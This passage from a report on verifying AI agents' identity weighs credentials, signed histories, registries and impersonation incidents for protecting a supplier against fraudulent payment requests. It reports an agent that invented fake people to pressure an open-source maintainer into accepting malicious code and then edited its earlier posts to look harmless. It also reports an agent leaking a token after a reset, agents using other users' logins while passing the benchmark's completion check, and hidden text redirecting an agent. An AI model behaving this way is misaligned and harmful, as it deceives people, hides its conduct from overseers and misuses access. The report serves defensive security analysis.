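An impostor can also pass the check without any record of the shared history, by relaying messages between the two real parties. He contacts the supplier as the buyer's agent, and at the same time contacts the buyer's agent as the supplier. When the supplier asks what was wrong with a March delivery, he forwards the question to the buyer's agent and sends back the reply. The traditional illustration is a novice who plays two chess grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other, which ensures that he won't lose both games even if he doesn't know the rules.

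A relayed answer is the genuine agent's own answer, including its mistakes and its way of declining to answer. If the agent is willing to talk to the impostor, he therefore passes exactly as often as the agent does. The likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the supplier asks, so better questions, which help against guessing, don't help against relaying.

Some systems for contactless cards and car keys counter relays by measuring how long the reply takes, since relaying adds a delay. This method is unpromising for language models because forwarding a message takes a fraction of a second, while a model may take several seconds to reply, and that time varies with the length of the answer.

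It would help more if the agent signed each answer together with the name of the company asking and the request being made. To change bank accounts, the impostor would then need the genuine agent's signature on a request it never made. The supplier can also end the conversation and contact the agent at the address it has on file, which cuts out the impostor unless he also controls that address. Both protections come from a key or a known channel, and the memories add little.

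### Signed histories

The main proposal for protecting the record itself is to sign every change to it, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) develops this proposal in detail. It treats an agent's identity as a body of stored data, separate from the language model: a log of events, the working memory drawn from that log, and the agent's knowledge, beliefs, relationships, rules and description of itself.

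Whenever this data changes, somebody has to submit the old version, the new version and a "witness", a signed file that lists the changes, who authorised them and what evidence supports them. A storage service then signs a receipt containing hashes of both versions and the witness. Each receipt includes the hash of the previous version, so the receipts form a chain, and editing an old entry would break the chain from that point on. The event log is append-only, so corrections go in as new entries. The only exception is authorised deletions, which leave a marker. The agent can still summarise its working memory, because the original commitments remain in the log.

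The test repeats the listed changes to see whether they produce the new version, then checks authority, evidence, dates and several other conditions. It has three possible verdicts. Suppose the buyer moves its purchasing agent, with its memory, to another model. If the person responsible for the agent signed the move and everything else is in order, the verdict is "valid". If a contractor whom the buyer had excluded signed it, the verdict is "invalid". If the authorisation is missing and nothing contradicts the claim, the verdict is "indeterminate", and the buyer can supply the missing document. A proven contradiction always makes the verdict "invalid", even if documents are also missing, so a forger can't avoid that verdict by withholding paperwork.

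He and Yu also prove that no amount of examining the agent's data can replace this evidence. Imagine two claims that lead to the same stored data *x*, one from an authorised successor and the other from an unauthorised copy. A test that sees only *x* gets the same input both times, so

P(accept | authorised) = P(accept | unauthorised).

Even if the test involves chance, the unauthorised copy and the authorised successor are equally likely to pass. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it is when a faithful copy takes the Situated Identity Test. A test that never accepts the copy can never accept the successor either.

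They tried out the rules on computer-generated examples: 240 permitted changes, 240 forbidden ones and 96 with missing evidence.

| What the test looked at | Forbidden changes accepted | Permitted changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of old and new data | 60.0% | 78.8% |
| Overlap of memories | 100% | 100% |
| Chain of receipts only | 80.0% | 100% |
| All the checks | 0% | 100% |

Checking the receipts alone (80.0% in the third row) caught forged receipts and old versions passed off as new. It missed eight other types of forbidden change, including fabricated events, because a receipt proves that the service stored something but not that anyone had permission to change it.

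The perfect score in the last row shows only that the software follows its specification, because the program that generated the examples labelled them by the same rules that the test applies. He and Yu acknowledge this, and they have not run the test on real agents. Their measure of similarity was also crude, based on word counts. The theorem is the stronger reason to doubt similarity because it covers any measure, however sophisticated.

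A signed history protects against secret edits, but only partly against planting. A false statement in a genuine PDF can still enter the log with an accurate record of its source, though that record at least lets the buyer trace the bad payment instruction to the PDF. Signing does not stop extraction or relaying. When two companies deal with each other, it would also make sense for both to sign each entry at the time, as a driver gets a signature on a delivery note, so that neither could later change the record of the wet pallet on its own.

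The test's most important limit is that it can't distinguish the genuine agent from a copy, because it checks the record and not the program presenting it. A thief who takes the data together with all its witnesses has a complete and valid history, and can show a verifier exactly the same documents as the genuine agent. He and Yu outline what else a deployment would need, though their software doesn't include it. The deployment would keep a register of the current version and give each newly activated version a higher number. Only a running program that had authenticated itself under the current number could act.

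### When the agent has to recognise its user

The buyer's agent must also decide whether the person giving it instructions is really its user. Kirk and Daly, who work for the identity company Okta, tested what happens when an agent gets this wrong. In one scenario, they assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account a user used to control an OpenClaw agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the user's computer.

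The agent was cautious about secrets but not about who was asking. It agreed to keep an access token for one of the user's accounts out of the chat. The attacker then reset the agent, which cleared the earlier conversation, and the agent disclosed the token. Whoever controlled the messaging account controlled the agent and could delete or alter its long-term memory. So an attacker who takes over the messaging account of the buyer's purchasing manager can tell the genuine agent to answer the supplier's questions.

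This was a scenario staged by a company that sells identity controls for agents, and it has no reported success rate. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* quotes Kirk as saying that such attacks have to go "long and slow". The weakness is still easy to believe, because an agent that treats a chat account as proof of identity has no other way to check who is using it once somebody steals the account.

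Mix-ups can happen without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve many people from one shared memory, using AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 invented users. When an agent needed to log in, its memory returned another user's login details for 84.7% of the apps required. The agents hardly ever used them. With ordinary notes from past sessions, one model used another user's details in none of 60 runs.

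So and colleagues then removed the user's own login for one app and put in another person's, worded as if it were the user's record. Seven models used that login in 80% to 94% of runs, and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. They chose this situation to provoke mistakes, so these figures do not estimate how common the problem is. Some of the mistakes were hard to spot, because in 29 runs the agent passed the benchmark's check that it had done the task even though it had used another person's login.

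Naming each login's owner in otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Misuse also fell to zero where the usernames were phone numbers, so the models weren't just matching names. For Claude Sonnet 5, an owner label at the start of the line reduced misuse from 31 to 3 of 35 runs, while a label at the end reduced it only to 28. With a general instruction to use only the requester's own logins, misuse still occurred in 25 runs.

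But the agents relied on the label whether or not it was true. When the memory wrongly named the current user as the owner, one model used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs with one wording and 32 with another. A second model did so in 19 and 30 runs. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend that the software take the owner's name from an authenticated session when it writes the note. The system has to establish who the user is by some means other than the agent's memory before it can rely on that memory to keep users apart.

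## How can an institution vouch for an AI agent?

When a new purchasing clerk at the food company calls the supplier, the supplier relies on her employer instead of asking her about old deliveries. Her employer has checked who she is, decided what she may buy, and will pay for what she orders. Institutional verification would give an AI agent similar backing.

Two early papers set out the idea. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Outsiders could use it to look up the system's safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. Like an aircraft's registration number, it was meant to identify the system more than to show who it worked for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues added the employer by proposing three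 linked tokens: one identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records what the user allows the agent to do.

### What an employer does

| Step | For a purchasing clerk | For a purchasing agent | Whom the supplier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity at hiring | The employer looks at her passport | An issuer checks the company's records and registers the agent's public key | The issuer |
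| Named employer and supervisor | She has a contract and a line manager | The credential names the buyer and a responsible employee | The issuer and the buyer |
| References | Former employers describe her work | Other companies report on their dealings with the agent | The referees |
| Badge | She carries a staff card | The agent presents a signed credential | The issuer, and whoever guards the agent's key |
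| Role with limits | She may spend up to a set amount | The credential lists what the agent may do | The buyer, which sets the limits |
| Independent confirmation | The supplier telephones her head office | The supplier telephones the buyer | Its own record of the number |
| Dismissal | The employer takes back the card and warns customers | The issuer revokes the credential | The buyer to report problems, and the issuer to act |

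The comparison is imperfect. An issuer enrolling an agent can't tie a name to a body, only to a key and perhaps to the software's current configuration. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) requires each concurrently running instance of an agent to have its own identity, so a buyer running a thousand instances at once would need a thousand badges. The clerk also has reasons to behave, since she could lose her job or go to prison. An agent faces neither penalty, so the deterrent has to work on the buyer, and the supplier therefore needs to know which company would have to pay.

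A telephone call is a good check as long as the agent can't answer it. If the agent handles the purchasing department's email, it may write the confirming email itself. At a conference covered by Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov made the similar point that a passkey or password can't show whether a person or the agent approved something. iProov, which sells live face checks, proposes requiring one.

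Asking people to confirm every request wouldn't work either. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without thinking. The supplier should telephone only to confirm requests like a new bank account.

### The life of one credential

Most of the technical work concerns the badge. A common form is the verifiable credential, a signed set of statements in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe how one agent could use such a credential to identify itself to another. Suppose that an issuer, perhaps a bank or an identity company, gives the buyer's agent a credential with these invented contents:

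> Purchasing agent of the food company. May place orders up to €20,000 and query invoices. May not change payment details. Supervisor: head of purchasing. Valid until 31 December.

According to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, the World Bank recommends recording more than this, including who granted the authority, whether it is still in force and whether the agent may pass it on.

The process starts with enrolment, when the buyer's IT staff generate a pair of keys for the agent and the issuer checks that the food company exists and that the applicant may act for it. The supplier has to trust the issuer to do this properly, and the buyer's staff to give the private key to the right agent. Xu and colleagues assume in their security model that whoever sets up the agent and whoever issues the credential do so correctly.

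The agent's software then signs a request with its private key. The issuer checks the request and signs the statements with its own key. After that, nobody can raise the €20,000 limit without invalidating the issuer's signature. The supplier trusts the issuer to guard its signing key, since anyone who stole it could forge a credential for any agent.

On the morning of the bank-account message, the supplier's software sends the agent a fresh random number, called a nonce. The agent's software replies with a presentation, which Xu and colleagues write as

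*vp* = Present(*cred*, *nonce*, *sk*ₕ).

The agent uses its private key *sk*ₕ to sign the credential *cred* and the nonce together. A thief who has only copied the credential from an earlier exchange can't produce this signature, and the nonce stops him from reusing an old one. To guard against relaying, the agent should also sign the supplier's name and the request. The supplier is now trusting whoever controls the buyer's machine.

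The supplier should grant the request only if all of these are true:

- The issuer's signature on the credential is valid.
- The agent's signature on the presentation is valid, and the nonce is the one the supplier just sent.
- The credential has not expired, and the issuer has not revoked it.
- The credential permits what the message asks for.

The first check relies on the source from which the supplier got the issuer's public key, and the third relies on the issuer's list of revoked credentials.

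If hidden text has redirected the genuine agent, the message will pass the first three checks but fail the fourth, because the agent isn't allowed to change payment details. The supplier can refuse the change without finding out who was behind the message. A memory question wouldn't help, since the redirected agent still remembers everything. But the protection depends entirely on the buyer having set a sensible limit. If the buyer had allowed its agent to change bank details, the same message would pass all four checks.

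A credential issued in January also can't show what state the agent is in today. Xu and colleagues add a second challenge that requires the agent to provide evidence of its current working conditions, such as its context and workload. Their system took seconds to run on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and cost less than a dollar in fees.

If the buyer discovers a break-in, it tells the issuer, which revokes the credential by adding it to a revocation list. The supplier relies on the buyer to notice the break-in and the issuer to act quickly. Sharif's "agent passport" lets a verifier check the agent's identity offline, using only the issuer's public key, but a supplier that relied on this check alone wouldn't learn that the issuer had revoked the passport an hour ago.

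Issuers can reduce this problem by making credentials expire quickly. A thief who steals a 24-hour credential and its key at a random moment can use them for another 12 hours on average. A one-hour credential reduces that to 30 minutes, but an issuer serving a hundred agents then has to sign 2,400 credentials a day instead of 100. Neither lifetime helps if the thief can still get into the buyer's machine and renew the credential.

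An institution may also find it hard to revoke a single agent's access. OAuth, the standard that many services use to let one program act on a user's account, was designed for registered applications. Sharif points out that revoking access under OAuth affects the whole application, not just one agent running inside it.

### References and reputation

A credential can show that the agent works for the buyer, but not whether it does its job well. To find that out, the supplier could ask other suppliers whether the agent's orders were accurate and its complaints were fair.

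Sharif distinguishes attestation, a claim only as reliable as the person making it, from evidence, which anyone can check. A reference is attestation. A signed record of 200 orders would be evidence that somebody placed the orders, but not that the other suppliers were happy with them.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a public registry of agents that deliberately leaves out reputation. Drake compares it to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". Separate reputation services would use an agent's permanent identifier to look up its record. The registry would never reassign an identifier, so a fraudster couldn't take over an abandoned identifier with a good record, and a bad record would stay with an agent permanently.

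A bad record is a weak deterrent if an operator can easily abandon a disgraced identity and enrol a new one. The operator could also enrol fifty agents that all praise each other. To prevent both, Drake allows each security chip or security key to back only one identity in a registry's section of the system, and claims that this makes large-scale fraud "economically infeasible". The claim is doubtful in the supplier's case, because some accepted devices are USB security keys that cost about €50 each. Fifty fake referees would cost about €2,500, and the rebate is worth €40,000. A single reference from a company the supplier already knows would be better evidence than fifty from strangers.

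References also go out of date when the buyer changes the agent. If the buyer switches to a new model, the agent's record of paying on time is probably still useful, because the buyer was the one paying, but its record of haggling fairly may not be.

### What the existing schemes vouch for

The schemes on offer are not rival versions of the same badge, since they vouch for different things.

| Scheme | Who vouches | For what | What the supplier still wouldn't know |
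|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | The agent's operator | Its name, skills and address | Whether the description is true |
| Web Bot Auth | The provider that runs the agent | That the request came from its service | Which customer's agent sent it |
| On-behalf-of token | The service that manages the principal's access | That the principal delegated access to the agent | Whether the agent is doing what the principal wanted |
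| Verifiable credential | Any issuer | Whatever the issuer signed | Whether the issuer is reliable |
| Verifiable LEI | An issuer approved by GLEIF | The organisation, and people's roles in it | Whether the agent belongs to it, unless the organisation also signs for the agent |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The buyer, through its Microsoft directory | That the agent is registered with the buyer | How carefully the buyer registers agents |
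| Proposed public registries | An approved registrar | A lasting identity, and how well hardware protects its key | Whether anyone is responsible for the agent |

An Agent Card is a file that an operator publishes to describe its agent under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. The operator can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it, but Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves identity and authorisation decisions to other protocols. Anyone can publish a card, so the card alone doesn't prove who an agent is or what it is authorised to do.

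Web Bot Auth's signed requests give stronger evidence about the provider. This helps a website that wants to admit one AI company's agents and block unknown bots. It helps the supplier less, because the buyer and the thief may both be customers of the same AI company.

An on-behalf-of token deals with delegation. It names both the principal and the agent, so the agent doesn't have to pretend to be its user. The difficulties start when the agent delegates to another agent. If *P*₀ is what the buyer may do, *P*₁ what its agent may do and *P*₂ what a second agent hired by the first may do, then each set of permissions should fit inside the one before:

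*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂.

For example, an agent with a €20,000 limit could pass on a €5,000 limit to a second agent, but the second agent could not pass on €8,000. Otsuka and colleagues report that no deployed standard lets a verifier check the whole chain. They also doubt that the OpenID Foundation's plan to obtain people's consent through a separate channel is fast enough to keep up with agents.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees LEIs, the 20-character codes that banks use to identify companies. The verifiable LEI is a signed digital version. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that calls verifiable organisational identity critical to payments by agents. GLEIF has an interest in saying so, but the supplier does need to know which company it is dealing with before it sends anyone money.

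Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives an agent an entry in its company's directory, much like an employee's, and lets the company assign it a human sponsor. This mostly helps the buyer keep track of its own agents. It would help the supplier only indirectly, by making what the buyer says about its agents more reliable.

The registries exist only as proposals. Drake and Sharif each submitted an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and these two are individual submissions, not standards. Each lapses after six months unless its author renews or replaces it. Both authors list a company affiliation, and Drake's examples name Drake's own organisation, 1id.com, as an issuer of identities.

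Drake's design follows the system for internet domain names. A central authority sets the rules, registry operators keep the databases, and competing registrars enrol the agents. A company that owns a domain name can also run its own section of the register. Human operators are "accommodated but not required", so a valid entry might belong to an agent that nobody answers for. Making operators optional makes some sense if the aim is to recognise the same agent next year, but it leaves out what the supplier needs most from the employment model, which is someone who answers for the agent.

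For a change of bank account, the supplier would want to see a verifiable LEI for the buyer, a credential in which the buyer names this agent and permits this kind of request, and the agent's signature on the request itself. No single row of the table is enough, and the supplier should telephone the buyer even if it has all three.

### Where the work stood in late 2026

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. She writes that much of the discussion wasn't new, since the internet's standards bodies have worked on authentication and delegation for decades.

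In NIST's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys and how to link an agent's identity to a human one. Biometric Update reports that the paper drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of them, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The NCCoE has also decided that the project will cover consumers' agents as well as those inside companies.

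NIST received similar advice when it asked separately about agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies called for agents to have unique credentials that an issuer can revoke at machine speed.

In an August post based partly on the comments, NIST warned that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. It wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It considers this harder for consumers' agents, because the company an agent contacts has little control over how the agent identifies itself and may not be able to tell it from a person.

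*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, they closely resemble the employment model. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes are higher. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles, and it has yet to publish its practical guide with worked examples.

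Most everyday practice falls well short of this. The Gravitee survey found that many organisations still run their agents on shared API keys, and a company can't cancel such a key without cutting off every agent that uses it. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks. This is one author's count, and it covers servers rather than agents, but it suggests that an agent often can't verify the server it connects to either.

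On 11 November 2026, United Airlines said that it would block unauthorised third-party AI agents from booking flights. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United was worried about exposed account details, unintended purchases and misuse of frequent-flyer miles. United also argued that an agent checking in for a passenger might break federal rules, because passengers themselves must confirm that their bags contain nothing banned.

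Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* reports that agents need United's permission as well as the customer's, and that the airline has reserved the right to cancel bookings that break this rule. An agent with better credentials might therefore still be refused. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, also gave a commercial reason, quoted in Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*: "I don't want to create another middleman."

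Biometric Update reports that Delta lets agents make bookings through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible for overseeing the agents. This policy assigns responsibility without identifying the agent. The article describes an invented customer, Sarah, who gives an AI assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night somebody uses the assistant to redeem 120,000 of her miles, and the airline can't tell whether it was her husband or a hijacker. Under a policy like Delta's, Sarah would presumably have to argue about who should bear the loss.

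Other companies are also divided. The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it. Most companies probably haven't had to choose yet. Engadget reports that agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides in the week of Halloween, out of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled that week.

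### Privacy, central control and independent agents

An agent that identifies itself everywhere it goes may also expose its principal's activities. Flanagan asks how identifying agents will affect the people behind them. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio, a company that sells verifiable credentials, and his adviser Michael Zureik argue that websites can track a traveller whose agent shows them all the same key. Indicio's solution is to give the agent a separate, unlinkable connection to each business and to disclose only the details a task needs.

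This works against references, though, because a reputation service of the kind Drake describes needs every business to see the same identifier, which Indicio wants to prevent. Privacy seems more important than references for a household assistant. A company's purchasing agent has less need for privacy, although the company may not want its suppliers to find out who else it is negotiating with.

Central control is a related worry. Butterworth and Zureik point out that a company running a central list of approved agents would see every check and could charge for each one, and that a failure in its systems would disable every agent on the list. Verifiable credentials avoid some of this because a verifier can check the signature without contacting the issuer. Revocation brings back part of the problem, but an issuer can publish one list that covers thousands of credentials. The supplier downloads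 the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the supplier is checking.

Someone still has to decide which issuers to accept. Drake replies that registrars would compete and that the authority above them should include civil society and academics as well as technology companies, though the draft recommends this mix but doesn't require it. The same authority would approve registrars and decide which manufacturers' security chips the system accepts, so it would matter a great deal who ran it.

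The employment model also has no obvious place for an agent without an employer, such as one a hobbyist runs at home. In *Re*, a public comment on NIST's concept paper, astral100 (2026) asked for the project to include decentralised identifiers, which an agent on an open network can have without depending on one provider. Drake's register would admit agents without security hardware, but only at its lowest level of trust, and they would have to build a reputation from there. Drake also suggests that a financial service might accept only the top two levels, so an independent agent could be registered and still be shut out of important services.

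This exclusion is reasonable for a change of bank account, because the supplier needs a company it can hold responsible. It would be harder to justify for every request, since the supplier takes little risk by sending ten boxes to an unregistered agent that has paid in advance.

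## How have impostors got past institutional checks?

The employment model protects the supplier only if somebody checks the agent's credential, nobody else has a copy of it, the person who approved the agent understood what they were approving, and new credentials are hard to get. Each condition has failed in a real attack or in researchers' tests.

### Names that nobody checks

When a program visits a website, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. One of OpenAI's agents uses the name ChatGPT-User, but any other program can send the same name. Email has a similar weakness, because a thief writing to a supplier can enter "Purchasing Agent" as the sender's name.

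For *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, the security company DataDome sent a program posing as ChatGPT-User to 698,214 websites. The program got into 79.7% of them, and 17.8% stopped it. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that ChatGPT-User visits from, so any of these sites could have detected the fake by checking its address.

DataDome concludes that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a genuine agent from an attacker, but its test didn't compare the fake agent with bots that gave no agent's name. In an earlier DataDome test, covered by the technology site ITPro, websites detected fake Chrome browsers and bots using curl (a simple download tool) only 21% of the time. So roughly the same share of bots got in without pretending to be an AI agent. Most of the sites were probably letting nearly everyone in rather than trusting ChatGPT's name, which does little harm on public pages.

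Impersonation matters more where a visitor can sign in or spend money. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports research by the security company Radware, which points out that website owners used to assume good bots only read pages. They could therefore treat any bot that submitted a form as suspicious. AI agents have to submit forms to book and buy things, so owners who want their business have to allow this. An impostor using an agent's name then gets the same permission.

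The security company Cequence found that established agents signed in, booked, bought or managed an account on 13% of their visits in November 2026, up from 1.4% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. Over those six months, Cequence blocked 37,917 visits from bots that used agents' names while looking for keys, configuration files and administrators' pages. These visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of about 1,450 a day in October.

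Cequence's largest case is a different kind of attack, in which attackers tried out stolen usernames and passwords under the name of a popular consumer agent. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits under that name in one October week, all to its sign-in page. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Every visit returned an error, so the attackers apparently didn't get into any accounts. The figure is evidence that criminals think an agent's name is worth using, but we can't infer much from it about how often the name helps them.

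An impostor can give an agent's name as reliably as the real agent can, so a name has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a visitor is genuine. Those odds vary widely between websites. In figures from early 2026, DataDome found that nearly 2.4% of requests in the name of PerplexityBot were fraudulent, so the odds that such a request was genuine were about 40 to 1. Among Cequence's customers, 63% of visits in the name of Perplexity's agents were looking for secrets. If all of those were impostors, the odds of a genuine visit were at best 37 to 63. The two companies have different customers, may be counting different agents and both sell protection against bots, so a website can't infer its own odds from either figure.

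The remedy is for agents to sign their requests, as they do under Web Bot Auth. An impostor that copies an agent's name still can't produce its signature. This works only if websites check the signatures, and most of the sites in DataDome's test didn't use the address list already available to them. It also works only for agents that sign. DataDome estimates that 80% of agents offer no reliable way to verify them, so a site that insisted on proof would turn most genuine agents away. If the site exempts some agents, attackers will impersonate one of those. Radware warns that attackers already prefer to impersonate whichever agent has the weakest verification.

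A valid signature also can't rule out an attacker who uses the genuine service. DataDome says attackers have used ChatGPT's infrastructure to attack a website's database. Such requests come from OpenAI's computers, so they would presumably carry a valid signature if OpenAI signed its traffic. Cequence recommends reserving extra checks for the most important moments, such as a change of payee, which is what the supplier's message asks for.

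### Tokens that outsiders could read

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, gave each agent a token to send with its posts. The site could therefore verify only that whoever posted under an agent's name had that agent's token, and at the end of January 2026 almost anyone could have had it.

*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how outsiders could read and change Moltbook's entire database. It held about 1.5 million agents' tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. With the tokens, an outsider could post and send messages as any of these agents, including the best-known ones with the highest reputation scores. Wiz doesn't report that anyone did this, but another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same hole.

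Moltbook kept a copy of every agent's token in one database, so the tokens could be stolen however carefully the owners guarded their own copies. A register of public keys would be safer if outsiders could only read it, since nobody can sign with a public key. But outsiders could also write to Moltbook's database, so an attacker could have replaced an agent's public key with his own, and everything he signed would then have passed the check.

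Short-lived tokens would have limited the damage once Moltbook closed the hole. Moltbook secured the table of tokens at 23:29 UTC on 31 January, 101 minutes after Wiz first contacted it. If each token had lasted an hour, every copied token would have stopped working by 00:29, without anyone having to work out which ones were stolen. But while the hole was open, an outsider could have returned every hour to copy the new tokens. The table also held the codes that people used to claim ownership of an agent, and a thief with one of those might have been able to obtain new tokens indefinitely.

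Expiry also doesn't undo what happened before the tokens expired. After Moltbook closed access to the table of tokens, Wiz found that outsiders could still edit posts, and changed one to prove it. Wiz therefore questions the integrity of all posts, votes and reputation scores from the exposure period. Some private messages also contained keys for OpenAI accounts. Moltbook couldn't cancel those keys, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the keys alone whether a stranger was using them.

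### Approvals won by deception

If a company will issue a credential to a thief's own agent, he doesn't need to steal one. In November 2026 the security company Proofpoint showed how this could happen with Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the directory where companies register their agents.

Companies create agents in this directory from templates called blueprints, which set the agents' credentials and permissions. A company can approve a blueprint that another organisation designed, which is useful when it buys an agent from a software vendor. TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* reports that an attacker can also design a blueprint and persuade an employee to approve it. The approval page is a genuine Microsoft page, so staff who check the web address to spot fake login pages will find nothing wrong.

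Microsoft's directory would then correctly show that the company had approved the agent, even though the employee who approved it didn't know who was behind it or what it was for. The attacker can use one approved blueprint for up to 250 agent identities. Some of the permissions these identities inherit don't appear in Microsoft's administration portal, according to IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio*. The article also makes clear that Proofpoint demonstrated a technique and did not discover a criminal campaign. Nobody knows how many employees would fall for it.

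If a thief got an agent into the food company's directory this way, and the supplier telephoned the IT department to check, the department could well confirm that the agent was the company's. The supplier should instead ask the purchasing or finance manager whether the company has changed banks, because the answer doesn't depend on the directory being right.

Proofpoint recommends limiting who may approve outside agents and giving each agent as few permissions as possible. It also notes that a blueprint keeps the same identifier in every organisation that approves it. Once one victim has recognised a malicious blueprint, other companies can search for the identifier and remove all the blueprint's agents together.

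Limits on what ordinary employees can approve don't apply to administrators. Techzine's *How attackers use Microsoft agents to steal OAuth tokens* covers an earlier technique that also relied on a genuine Microsoft site, and notes that administrators can approve unverified outside applications even where other staff can't. Only administrators can grant permissions across a whole organisation, so the most damaging approvals come from the people these limits don't cover. A company could require two administrators to agree, although both would see the same genuine page.

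A careful approval can also let an impostor in later. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can access all the agents based on it, in every organisation that uses it. If the food company approves an honest vendor's agent in March and somebody breaks into the vendor in June, the approval then covers the intruder.

### Identities made in bulk

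Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook put no limit on how quickly anyone could register agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said he could have registered a million in minutes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*. Moltbook also didn't check whether an AI was behind an account, so people could post as agents.

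This makes any reputation system based on accounts easy to cheat. If Moltbook had held a vote with one vote per account, one person who registered another 1.5 million accounts could have matched everybody else put together. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. References have the same weakness. Suppose that a reliable agent is three times as likely as an unreliable one to get a good reference from a given customer. Five independent references would multiply the odds that the agent is reliable by

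3⁵ = 243.

But if operators can write all five references themselves, an unreliable agent is just as likely to have them as a reliable one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and adding more references written the same way would not change it.

Cheap identities also let an operator escape a bad record. To see how expensive a new identity would have to be to prevent this, suppose that every fraud comes to light and ruins the name behind it. Let *G* be the gain from one fraud, *c* the cost of a new identity, and *L* the profit the operator loses while the new name earns the trust that the old one had. Fraud doesn't pay if

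*G* < *c* + *L*.

If a new identity costs nothing and everybody trusts newcomers immediately, both *c* and *L* are zero and any fraud is profitable. With the €40,000 rebate and an identity that costs €50, *L* would have to be more than €39,950 to deter fraud. The supplier can raise *L* by giving new agents only small orders and no credit for a long time, but honest newcomers would lose the same business because nobody can tell them apart from a cheat with a new name.

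In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an agent use invented identities to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had access to the open internet, was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Anyone can propose changes to the project's code, but only its maintainers can approve them. To win approval, the agent researched the maintainers, created several fake people and used them to pressure one maintainer. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

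A single agent used false supporters and thought about abandoning a name that had lost its credibility. GitHub, which hosts the project, had vouched only that each account existed and that its posts came from someone with access to it. The maintainer still refused the code. A reviewer can judge code by reading it, whoever sent it, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. The supplier can't judge an account number this way, because a thief's looks just like anyone else's.

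AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Across 122 runs with several models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, most of them from one sustained effort by this agent. It isn't certain how far the agent understood that the people were real. We therefore can't estimate from this case how often agents would do this in ordinary use, but it shows that an agent can invent supporters without being told to. The agent also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used the accounts. Even an account with a consistent history may therefore have been used by several agents.

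Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that security specialists responded by warning about approvals that depend on one person's judgement. A second approver would help if the project chose that person in advance. Counting supportive comments from strangers would make things worse, because the agent could write as many as it needed.

Charging for identities is the more general remedy, and it works well against mass-produced identities. If each of Moltbook's 1.5 million agents had needed a €50 security key, as some would under Drake's proposed registry, the keys would have cost €75 million. But the agent in AISI's test needed only a few supporters, and a thief who expects €40,000 could easily afford keys for that many. A fee high enough to deter him would also keep out a hobbyist with one honest agent. A thief can also avoid the fee by taking over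 identities that other people have already paid for.

### The same problem with human employees

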